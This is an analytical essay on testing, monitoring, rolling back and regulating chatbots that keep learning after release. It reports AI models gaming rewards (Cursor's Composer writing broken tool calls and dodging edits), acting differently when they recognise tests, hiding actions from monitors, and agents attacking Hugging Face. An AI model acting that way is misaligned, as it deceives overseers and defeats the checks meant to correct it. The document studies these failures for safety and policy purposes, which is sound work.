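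If none of the 60 ordinary runs fails, the developer can say with 95% confidence, by the same arithmetic as before, that fewer than about 5% of such months would go wrong. But if each month carries a 5% risk, the chance of at least one bad month in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. To show with the same confidence that the yearly risk is under 10%, the developer would need about 340 runs without a failure, or 20 million conversations.

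Even this assumes that every month starts from a state as good as S₀. If the chatbot just keeps learning, 30-day runs don't show how it will behave on day 45. In a related point, OpenAI says in a post on the safety of long-running models that an evaluation is most useful when it matches the mix and length of real use. The easiest remedy is to run full tests more often, and for changes to the weights, this moves the developer back towards batch updating.

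### Simulated users and recognised tests

These figures describe only the simulated users. If one language model plays all 2,000 users in all 60 runs, the runs share its biases and are less independent than they look. The model may never simulate a user who sulks, lies about their age or comes back drunk. Confidence limits don't account for such differences between simulated and real users, and adding runs won't reduce them.

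Developers can test a new model on real conversations before releasing it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent chats, removing the old model's last reply and having the candidate model write a new one. Across about 1.3 million conversations, the method's estimates of how often different kinds of bad behaviour would occur after release were typically off by a factor of 1.5, though the worst errors were far larger. The method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Outside testers can use public chat logs instead, but their estimates have larger errors, and OpenAI cautions elsewhere that older logs may miss failures that show up in current use.

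But the method tests a fixed candidate on one reply at a time. Learning depends on how people respond to what the chatbot now does, and recordings only show how they responded to the old version. In the café example from ChatGPT's flattery problem, no recording shows whether the would-be owner would have given the new, more flattering answer a thumbs-up. I know of no way around this except to test with real people. The developer could run the same update procedure on 2,000 paid volunteers for a month and compare the result with the simulated runs. A large difference would mean that the limits found in simulation don't apply to real users.

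Models can also detect when they are being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes the company's own tests and their weaknesses. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that each generation of OpenAI's models is better at spotting signs of a test, such as invented data or inconsistent replies from tools, so a new model may detect a test environment that the previous one did not.

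Models can also look less safe in a test than in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six OpenAI models handled warnings in a test and at similar moments in real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, Infobae reports. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they guessed the test's purpose correctly, but in only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. Telling models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them a right or wrong purpose did. The tests only approximately matched the real cases.

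A newer model from another company may behave differently. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a task in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when a line in the prompt said that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for its predecessor. The post calls these findings very tentative, and they come from a single environment, but they are reason enough not to assume that a model's recognition of a test is harmless.

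Comparing the learning copy with a frozen copy removes part of this problem, since both face the same test and may recognise it equally well. The comparison fails if the learning copy gets better at recognising tests, which it might well learn to do during a month with artificial users. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 took real conversations for tests 5.4% of the time and replayed conversations for tests 5.1% of the time, against nearly 100% for some standard benchmarks. The developer could therefore get a second score by hiding some of the harmful requests inside replayed conversations. If the chatbot refuses the obvious requests but answers the hidden ones, the developer can't rely on its score for the obvious ones.

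### A sketch of a safety case

A safety case for the chatbot that updates nightly should open with a claim specific enough to be proved wrong. For example, the developer could claim that for 30 days after release, if the update procedure stays the same and no more than a stated number of accounts are hostile, the chatbot will very probably stay within stated limits of the tested version, and that the developer can restore that version within an hour. Each step of the argument for this claim then needs support.

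| Step in the argument | Evidence | What would undo it |
|---|---|---|
| The starting checkpoint is acceptable | The usual release tests | The model recognised the tests |
| Ordinary use seldom makes it worse | Repeated runs against a frozen copy, with known doses as a check | Real users differ from simulated ones |
| Attackers need more accounts than they can get | Scripted attacks with rising numbers of accounts | A new attack, or cheaper accounts |
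| It gains no dangerous ability | Runs on expert material, without safety training | Users supply better material |
| It does not pass on secrets | Planted secrets, sought from other accounts | A better way of extracting them |
| The developer can undo what goes wrong | Unannounced rollback drills | Damage that nobody notices |

I would trust the second row least. Its numbers look the most exact, but they depend on an assumption about people that can't be checked in the sandbox. A developer with good volunteer data could defend relying on those numbers for a modest release. A developer with only simulated users has shown only that its update procedure works in simulation.

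Someone other than the developer should examine the case for release, because the developer chose the limits, the simulated users and the number of runs. In November 2026, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described a plan for Transluce staff to spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations. Six weeks is long enough to watch a full 30-day run, though the pilot isn't about continual learning.

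The case also covers only one update procedure. If the developer loosens a filter, enlarges the training steps or starts training on a new kind of feedback, it has to repeat the test runs, even if it hasn't changed the deployed weights.

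## What should be checked after release, and when should learning stop?

In a safety case, the developer predicts how a chatbot will change in use, and after release it has to check whether the chatbot is changing that way. With batch updating, the obvious time to check is at each update. A careful developer collects and filters conversations, trains a copy of the model on them, and puts the copy through a release gate. If the copy passes, the developer gives it to a small share of users, perhaps 1%, and leaves everyone else on the old version. The developer then compares the two groups and either widens the release or withdraws the new version.

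Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has published an unusually detailed account of repeating most of this cycle several times a day. Its models write software, so some of what works for Cursor won't work for a general chatbot that people ask for medical or marriage advice.

### Cursor's short cycle

Cursor began with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next action and suggests it. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggestions people accept and reject. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion earns 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25 on average. Training therefore teaches the model to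 show nothing when the chance of acceptance is below 25%.

The method needs users' reactions to the version now in training, so Cursor has to release each version before it can take the next training step. In September 2025 one round took 1.5 to 2 hours, and Jain mentions no test between training and release. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01), which means Tab had mostly learned to withhold suggestions that users would have rejected.

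By March 2026 Cursor was doing something similar with Composer, a model that edits files and runs commands. According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the company collects billions of tokens from use, turns users' reactions into rewards, and adjusts all the weights. It then tests the new version on several benchmarks, including its own CursorBench, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The process takes about five hours. This is batch updating with very short batches, though Cursor calls it "real-time", because each version is a separate checkpoint that the company tests before users get it.

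Cursor wants data from real use because, according to Jackson and colleagues, simulating a computer is much easier than simulating the person using it. They report that in A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in people's code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. These are the company's own figures, without margins of error. Jackson and colleagues don't describe a filter against hostile users or say whether every version goes to a small group first.

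Composer also gets feedback quickly, usually within an hour of suggesting an edit. Code that doesn't run is easy to spot, and the user is a programmer with a reason to notice. Someone who opens a café on a chatbot's advice may need a year to find out that the advice was bad.

### How Composer exploited its reward

Cursor's model Composer learned two ways to avoid a bad score without doing better work, and one was to write invalid tool calls. A tool call is a request in a fixed format that the model has to write to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to write broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples could not count against it. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and scoring them as failures. A chatbot developer that discards messy conversations could make Cursor's original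 mistake.

In the other exploit, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky, because part of its reward came from the edits it made and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Programmers often want such questions, but a quirk in the reward meant that the incentive never reversed, and Composer would have made fewer and fewer edits. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

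Jackson and colleagues argue that exploits are a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with, because real users have work to finish and will react badly. They see each attempt as a bug report. This is persuasive for faults that annoy people, but less so for code that runs but omits a security check, since such code might stay in a project for years and count as a success the whole time. The argument is least persuasive for flattery, because users reward it.

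The gate can miss problems too. Cursor concedes in its announcement of Composer 2.5 that existing benchmarks are not very good at measuring communication style or how much effort a model puts into a task. Federico Cassano says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes detect that it is running in a simulation of a user's computer. Both are good reasons to follow the gate with a limited release to real people.

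### How many conversations one comparison takes

A limited release helps only if enough people use the new version for a fault to show. Suppose that a chatbot does something seriously wrong in one conversation in 10,000, and the developer wants to know whether an update has doubled that rate. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching a real doubling. With *p*₀ as the old rate and *p*₁ as the doubled one, the usual approximation for the number of conversations is

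*n* = [1.645 √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The formula gives about 80,000 conversations. In that many, the developer should see about eight failures if nothing has changed and sixteen if the rate has doubled. If it sounds the alarm at 13, it will catch 81% of real doublings and raise a false alarm about 6% of the time. (The figures miss their targets slightly because failures come in whole numbers.)

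This assumes that the developer already knows the old rate. If it has to measure the rate for both versions, it needs about 185,000 conversations with each. The developer also has to recognise failures. At one minute per conversation, a person would need 33 working weeks to read 80,000 conversations, so in practice a classifier has to read most of them.

For ChatGPT, 80,000 conversations is a small sample. A product with 5,000 conversations a day would take sixteen days to collect that many from all its users, and more than four years if only 1% of them have the new version. Its developer can still release an update every week, but won't know before the next one whether this failure has doubled. How often a developer updates should depend on how fast it can check, and the developer of a small product may have to settle for detecting only larger increases.

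Testing every update also produces false alarms. If a developer tests twenty harmless updates at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. At one version every five hours, twenty updates take about four days. A team that gets a false alarm most weeks will probably start to ignore alarms.

The developer could set a stricter significance level for each test, such as 0.25%, which lowers the chance of any false alarm in twenty updates to about 5%. But it would then need about 160,000 conversations per update to catch a doubling as reliably as before. Alternatively, it could repeat the test on fresh conversations after any alarm and act only if the second test also raises one. This protects about as well against false alarms and uses fewer conversations on average, because most updates need only one test. But the two tests together catch only 64% of real doublings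 (0.8 × 0.8), so it is important to hold the update back during the second test and to test the next version even if this one passes.

### A hundred acceptable steps

Release gates usually compare a new version with the one before it and allow for a little noise. Suppose a developer accepts any update that raises the rate of unsafe answers by no more than 0.1 percentage points. A hundred updates that each add the full 0.1 points would all pass, but together they would raise a chatbot's rate from 0.5% to 10.5%. At Cursor's fastest pace, a hundred updates would take three weeks.

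As in the tests before release, the remedy is to compare each new version with a fixed reference version, normally the one that passed those tests, and to limit the total change from it. This also takes far fewer test requests than comparing each version only with the one before it, because small changes between versions can add up to a larger one that is easier to detect. Detecting a rise from 0.5% to 0.6% takes about 33,000 test requests, while detecting a rise from 0.5% to 1.5% takes only about 500.

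The subjects users ask about change, so the developer has to test the old reference version on current requests too, rather than rely on its earlier scores. The developer also must not replace the reference whenever a comparison becomes inconvenient. A new reference should have to pass the full pre-release tests, and the developer should keep the old one for comparison.

### When every user has a different version

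These checks don't work if each user has a separate version. Someone who has ten conversations a day would need 22 years to produce the 80,000 needed to test one version, and her version would keep changing during that time. A shared model that updates every minute is no easier to test. The developer would need 115 million conversations a day to test all 1,440 versions, and would have to judge each one before the next replaced it. There are four partial substitutes.

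The developer can test a random selection of users' versions each day. By the calculation used before release, even if 3,000 tests find no failures, a thousand in a million versions could still be faulty. The developer should sample more heavily from versions that have changed most from the original or whose notes contain instructions. A program can run the tests on a temporary copy without anyone reading the user's notes.

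RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method, whose training algorithm restrains the size of each update through "clipping". Roughly, the algorithm stops encouraging a change once an output has become a set fraction more or less likely. This helps to prevent sudden collapse, but it doesn't limit the total change over many updates. If each update makes a reply a fifth more likely, ten updates make it about six times as likely. The developer therefore also needs a limit on total distance from the reference, preferably one defined in terms of behaviour.

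**Automatic probes.** Before accepting an update, a program can send the updated chatbot 50 harmful requests. If the chatbot now answers one in five such requests, the chance that it refuses all 50 is about one in 70,000. If it answers one in a hundred, that chance is 61%. The probes will therefore almost always detect a large increase in harmful answers but will often miss a small one. The developer also has to keep the probes out of the training data and the user's memory.

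The developer can set learned changes to expire after, say, 30 days unless the user confirms them or the developer tests them again. This limits how long a mistake lasts even if nobody finds it. The rule shouldn't apply to everything in memory, because users shouldn't have to mention a peanut allergy every month. Notes that the chatbot inferred could expire, while notes that the user typed do not. With weights, the developer can't individually remove the things learned last month, but it can reset a user's adapter to its original state and train it again on recent material.

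A developer that wants to update every user's weights every minute would need all four of these, and would still know less about its product than Cursor knows about Composer. That is a strong reason to store personal learning in short, readable notes if they work well enough.

### What monitoring misses

Between updates, the developer has to rely on signals from use. Meta's experience showed that users' flags reveal little about offensive replies. What users do next is often more informative, as Cursor found with edits and dissatisfied replies. But these signals still measure satisfaction, and they don't capture harm to people outside the conversation.

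A classifier can check every conversation, but its results are hard to use when failures are rare. Suppose it catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand. In 80,000 conversations with eight failures, it raises about 80 false flags and seven correct ones. If the failure rate doubles, the total rises only from about 87 to 94, which is too small a change to distinguish from ordinary random variation. Somebody therefore has to read the flagged conversations, though reading 90 takes only an afternoon. People should also read a random sample of unflagged conversations, because that is the only way to find failures the classifier doesn't recognise.

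Outside reports help with faults that someone can demonstrate. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026) describes how OpenAI pays for reports of safety problems and requires a hijacked agent's bad behaviour to be reproducible at least half the time. The rule keeps out flukes, but it would also exclude a failure that appears once in 10,000 conversations. If a chatbot keeps learning, a fault might disappear in the next update or exist only in the version used by the person who reports it. The report should therefore record the exact version and memory state, with the user's permission, so that staff can reproduce the fault later.

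Monitoring can also miss agents' actions. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that outside researchers found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors.

A monitoring signal also becomes less useful once the developer trains on it, as users' clicks did in the GPT-4o update. The developer should keep at least one measure out of training, such as the judgments of people who read a random sample.

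### Undoing an update

When a check fails, the developer should stop the learning before starting the repair. OpenAI needed about a day to return ChatGPT to the earlier GPT-4o in 2025. A developer that released a new version every five hours would release four more in that time, possibly with the same fault.

For weights, the developer then has to choose a checkpoint to restore. The latest one before the alarm may already be bad, because an alarm often sounds long after the trouble starts. If a fault takes a week to notice, Cursor's fastest schedule would have produced over 30 checkpoints in that time. The developer can find the first bad one in about five tests by testing the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. This search works only if the fault appeared and stayed. With slow drift there is no first bad version, and the developer has to return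 to the last one within its limit on total movement.

Restoring the weights leaves the cause of the fault in place. The conversations that led to it are still in the collected data, and the next round of training may reproduce it. Conversations with the faulty version are suspect too, since their ratings are for replies that the restored version wouldn't give. The developer has to set aside both groups of conversations until someone has examined them.

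Each note in the chatbot's memory should carry its date, its source (the user, a web page, or the chatbot's own inference) and the version of the model that wrote it. The developer can then remove what the faulty version inferred and keep what users typed. It should then reapply every deletion that users have requested since the backup. Summaries are harder to repair, because one bad note may have affected a whole paragraph, so the developer has to rebuild them from the notes that remain. The developer should also tell users why their chatbot has forgotten something, or they may teach it the same thing again.

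### Rules for pausing

The developer should decide what will make it stop before it has seen the results. A threshold written down in advance makes it harder to rationalise a choice like OpenAI's in April 2025, when it put users' approval ahead of its testers' unease. With the numbers used so far, a developer might commit itself to rules like these:

| Signal | Level fixed in advance | Response |
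|---|---|---|
| Serious failures in 80,000 sampled conversations | 13, when eight are normal | Hold the update and repeat the test |
| Unsafe answers to a changing set of harmful requests | 1 percentage point above the reference version | Pause learning and investigate |
| Any behaviour that moves the same way for ten updates | A fixed amount in total, even if each step passed | Pause learning until someone explains it |
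| One user's planted secret appears in another's chat | Once | Pause learning and roll back |
| Monitoring stops working | One hour | Pause learning |

Who can change the thresholds matters more than their exact levels. If the team responsible for growth can raise a threshold on the day the chatbot crosses it, the threshold does not constrain that team. Someone outside the team should have to approve any change, and the developer should record it.

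Pausing learning is much less disruptive than withdrawing a chatbot. Users keep the version they have, and the company loses some improvement, which at Cursor is a few hours' worth for each missed cycle. The developer can therefore justify pausing on fairly weak evidence, provided the current version is safe. If it isn't, the developer has to roll back or take the chatbot offline, because pausing would leave users with the unsafe version.

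A developer should need more than a week without problems before it restarts a chatbot's learning. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new failures that appeared while staff used a long-running model internally, and that existing tests had not detected. The company suspended access, built new tests from the failures, worked on the model's alignment and added monitoring. This is the right order, because a developer that restarts learning without a test for the fault cannot tell whether it is returning.

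Even a required check at the end of each update may come too late for agents, because they can use tools and cause damage while training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, another OpenAI post, says that the company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

A chatbot should stop learning permanently if its updates bring gains too small to measure, because each update still carries risk. It should also stop if its number of users falls so low that checking an update takes longer than the interval between updates. In either case, a fixed version with occasional, fully tested replacements is the better product.

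### Telling people what went wrong

The public shouldn't need a lawsuit to learn how many safety incidents a chatbot has had, because users can't judge its safety record if they hear only about the failures that reach the newspapers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that when California sued OpenAI in November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta said an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has tested that claim yet.

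An incident report on a system that learns needs some information that a report on a fixed system doesn't. The developer should give the first and last affected versions, identify whether the fault came from weights, memory or something else, and estimate how many users received it. It should report whether something the system learned from one user affected others, and what remained after the rollback. If the fault was in the memory stored for one user, the developer has to contact that user directly, because a public notice is of little use to them. Reports should also cover updates that the gate stopped. If a developer has rejected 30 of 400 updates, its gate may be good or its update procedure may be poor, and outsiders need that number before they can start to investigate which.

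### Outside evaluators who stay

Outside testers commonly examine a model around its release and then stop. That schedule suits a model that stays the same, but even then later testing can find new flaws. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, had early access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and kept testing it after release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the center found two new vulnerabilities and at first thought they were useless to an attacker. The center then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent to build an attack that worked about half the time and could have let an outsider impersonate users on websites they were logged into.

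Evaluators also have to be free to publish unfavorable findings. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report in May and said the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, METR found that the staff survey Anthropic relied on provided little evidence about overall risk.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to go further and give independent evaluators employee-level access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by mid-October, six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to Anthropic's internal systems. Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from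 going rogue* points out that one of them, Accenture, is paid by Anthropic and already runs a joint business group with it.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, on terms more restrictive than it had promised. Transluce says its access is not "employee-level" and that it can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes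 the projects but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

None of the published plans is about a chatbot that learns from the public, and several of their terms would suit one poorly. During a six-week pilot like Transluce's, a chatbot updated at Cursor's fastest pace would go through about 200 versions. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or overconfident. METR can't see customer data at Anthropic, which is reasonable for privacy, but a continually learning model would learn from such data. And if updates rejected by the gate count as internal-only models, an evaluator on Transluce's terms couldn't tell the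 public about them.

A learning chatbot needs evaluators with ongoing access to every released checkpoint, the reference version and the log of updates. They could test each version with a set of questions that the developer never sees, so that training couldn't fit the model to them. They could also use ordinary accounts to repeat the test with planted secrets and to run a similar test with planted false claims. These two tests would require the developer's permission, but not access to its offices or to customer data.

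## What do laws and company safety policies require when a released system changes?

Most laws and company policies require a new safety assessment when a developer makes a large enough change to a released system, and they often leave the developer to judge what is large enough. A chatbot that changes slightly with every update may never trigger such a rule. Rules that also require assessments at fixed intervals handle gradual change better, though a chatbot can still become dangerous between assessments.

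Suppose a large developer gives its chatbot a new shared update every five hours, which is Cursor's fastest pace. At launch the chatbot succeeds in 5% of attempts at a set of difficult hacking tasks, and the developer has decided that 30% would be dangerous. Each update raises the success rate by 0.05 percentage points. Detecting an increase that small would take more than a million attempts, so every version looks as safe as the one before. The chatbot reaches 30% at update 500, after about 104 days, and 55% at update 1,000, after about seven months.

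### High-risk systems in Europe

The EU's AI Act has rules specifically for systems that keep learning, but only for those it classes as high-risk. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current text. Under Article 15(4), the provider (usually the developer) must reduce "as far as possible" the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence what it learns from next. For example, if only the ten job applicants a program ranks highest get interviews, the program might learn from the results that it ranked them well. Article 15(5) also requires measures against data poisoning where appropriate.

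Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market. It needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn, and to its performance, do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The amendments of July 2026 did not change the wording of this exception, which matches the older text on the European Commission's *Article 43* page.

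How much the exception excuses depends on how specific the provider's description must be. If a provider could write only that its chatbot will improve through use, the exception would cover almost any change. A stricter reading seems better, because the provider must also have determined the changes in performance beforehand, and no provider plans for its chatbot to learn hacking. The definition refers to "a change", which leaves unclear whether many small changes count together as one. A court would probably look at the total, since a provider could otherwise avoid reassessment by updating more often. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the AI Office, which oversees the Act within the Commission, was still drafting guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026.

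Article 43(2) lets the provider carry out the assessment itself for most high-risk uses that the Act lists, including employment and education. The same company may therefore write the list of permitted changes, approve it, and decide whether an update falls within it.

Article 72 partly makes up for this by requiring providers to monitor a system throughout its lifetime and check that it still complies. The Act's preamble (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) cites systems that continue to "learn" as one reason for the monitoring. A provider that has reason to think its system no longer complies must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, even if no single update was a substantial modification. This duty is probably more useful for gradual change than the reassessment rule, if the monitoring compares the system with the version first assessed.

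### Which chatbots count as high-risk?

A chatbot for entertainment, such as Tay, would normally fall outside these rules. A system counts as high-risk if its intended purpose is on the Act's list. It also counts if it is one of certain regulated products, or a safety component of one, and needs an outside assessment. Under draft guidelines from May 2026, a general assistant's purpose will include high-risk uses if its provider presents it as suitable for nearly everything without consistently excluding those uses, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the chatbot sorting job applications.

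A business can also bring a chatbot under the rules. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that a company can take on the provider's duties if it uses a general tool for a high-risk purpose, such as sifting CVs, or substantially modifies a high-risk system. It is less clear whether a company modifies a chatbot when its staff merely use it and it learns from them.

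None of this applies yet. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, states that late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities made compliance harder than expected.

### General-purpose models

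The hacking chatbot's developer already has duties under the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The rules took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

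The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a provider does after the start of the main training run as part of one model's life, so an updated model is still the same model in law. If the model has "systemic risk", the provider must assess that risk continuously until the model's life ends. The law presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and training done after release counts toward that total. A model that took 8 × 10²⁴ operations to train would reach the threshold after a thousand updates of 2 × 10²¹ operations each.

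According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a business that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. A thousand updates of about 2 × 10²¹ operations each would use 2% of the computation behind a model trained with 10²⁶ operations. A columnist in Mint objects to such thresholds because a small model that keeps learning could become very capable while staying below them. He is right that computation is a poor guide to what a model has learned, although counting the updates partly addresses this problem.

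The details are in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which helps companies demonstrate compliance. The code requires continuous risk assessment, with light tests at trigger points that the company sets, which can depend on time, computation or user access. A company must also update its report to the AI Office if it has reasonable grounds to think that its safety argument no longer holds, such as a material change in what the model can do or tends to do. If the cause is a "deliberate change" to the model, the company must complete a full assessment before releasing that change.

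This wording suits batch updating better than continual small updates. The developer of the hacking chatbot deliberately releases every update, but no single update undermines the safety argument. By the time the updates together undermine it, the public already has the chatbot. Once the developer becomes aware of the problem, it has a "reasonable amount of time" to update its report.

Companies must also update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, unless one of several exceptions applies. One exception covers models whose capabilities and tendencies have not changed, but a company can hardly claim this about a learning model without testing it. In the hacking example, the six-month report would arrive around update 875, when the chatbot succeeds in 49% of attempts and has been over the developer's limit for about 78 days.

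The code applies less clearly to persistent memory, because it covers models, and memory is usually part of the product around the model. Samwald and colleagues expect companies to consider that surrounding software, and a material change in how a product uses a model can require a new report. Adding a memory feature would probably count as such a change, but it is less clear whether the slow growth of users' notes would.

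### A plan for change that a regulator approves

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to medical devices in advance, including devices that use AI. Congress gave it this power in 2022, and in December 2024 it published final guidance for devices that use AI. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application each time.

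The plan has three parts. First, the manufacturer describes the permitted changes, including whether they will be automatic and whether they will reach every device or vary by hospital. Second, the manufacturer explains how it will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and install the update. Third, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for bleeding on brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from a new make of scanner, but only if the new version still finds at least 95% of bleeds in a set of scans it has never seen. To make the software detect tumours as well, the company would have to go back to the FDA, because that is a new use.

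The third part is the most useful for a chatbot that keeps learning, because there the manufacturer considers the combined effect of all the changes and compares the result with the unmodified device. A chatbot developer could do the same, and could also set the update procedure and its limits before release. Europe's exception for planned changes is similar, but for most listed uses no outside body approves the plan.

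The list of permitted changes is harder to apply to general chatbots. Software that reads brain scans has one task, and doctors can check its answer by establishing whether the patient was bleeding. Cursor's Tab is close to this, since a plan could permit it to change only which suggestions it shows. A general chatbot may learn the new ferry times, a habit of flattery and a little about hacking from the same week of conversations, and its developer can't list all of that in advance. The developer could instead list what must not change, such as the chatbot's refusal of harmful requests or its score on dangerous tasks, but that list would miss any harm nobody had thought of.

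In the Lawfare article *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) expects continual learning to push regulators towards continuous monitoring. They might inspect individual users' versions of a model, which would raise serious privacy concerns, or regulate how developers allow models to change. An approved change plan takes the second approach and would let a regulator do much of its work without reading anyone's conversations.

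### State laws in America

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Developers must publish a report on each new model of this kind, or "substantially modified" version of an existing one, by the time they release it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough to need a new report.

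The developer of the hacking chatbot therefore decides for itself which changes it must report. If it compares each version with the last, it will never have to report a substantial modification, whereas comparing each version with the launch version should reveal the problem in advance. The public can at least read which method it chose, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation if a large developer breaks its own framework. But the company can rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons.

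New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law and probably leaves the same gap. Colorado's 2024 law on AI discrimination, as first passed, had an exception much like Europe's for changes to a learning system that its operator had planned and documented.

### What companies have promised

California's law now gives some legal force to the triggers in companies' own policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain a good trigger for gradual change. In its 2025 versions, a model needed a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold rise in "effective compute", which is computation adjusted for better methods, or once six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. The hacking chatbot might never meet the first condition, but it would meet the second at about update 875. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote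 the policy to center on risk reports every three to six months. A report after three months would show the chatbot at 27%, still under the limit, but a reader who also knew the launch score would see that it was rising toward the limit.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers new frontier models, significant changes in how an existing model is deployed, and incremental updates that bring an unexpectedly significant increase in capability. No single update to the hacking chatbot brings such an increase, so this last provision applies only if OpenAI counts the combined increase from all the updates.

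Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, set a goal of re-evaluating models after every three months of fine-tuning progress or every sixfold rise in effective compute. The September 2025 version has no fixed schedule, but its tests have alert thresholds that should warn the company when a model may reach a dangerous level before the next round of testing.

The right margin depends on how fast the model learns. The hacking chatbot's score rises about 22 points in three months, so a developer that tests quarterly would have to act when the score reaches 8%, barely above its level at launch. With weekly tests, the developer could wait until 28%. A company that speeds up its updates without testing more often uses up its safety margin, even if the policy's wording stays the same.

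### Who is liable for what a chatbot learned?

Safety assessments will miss some harms, and someone then has to pay for the damage. Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, gives an example with three possible defendants. A developer takes effective precautions against racial discrimination in its model, a software company retrains the model for insurers, and an insurance agent unintentionally teaches the product to discriminate against clients while using it.

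The agent caused the change but may have had no way to see it. The software company knew that insurance carries a particular risk of discrimination. The developer knows most about models but may have had no control over this one by then. Wilf-Townsend does not choose among them. He argues that AI laboratories are convenient targets for regulation now because they have both the expertise and the control. Continual learning, he says, could give much of that control to people without the expertise.

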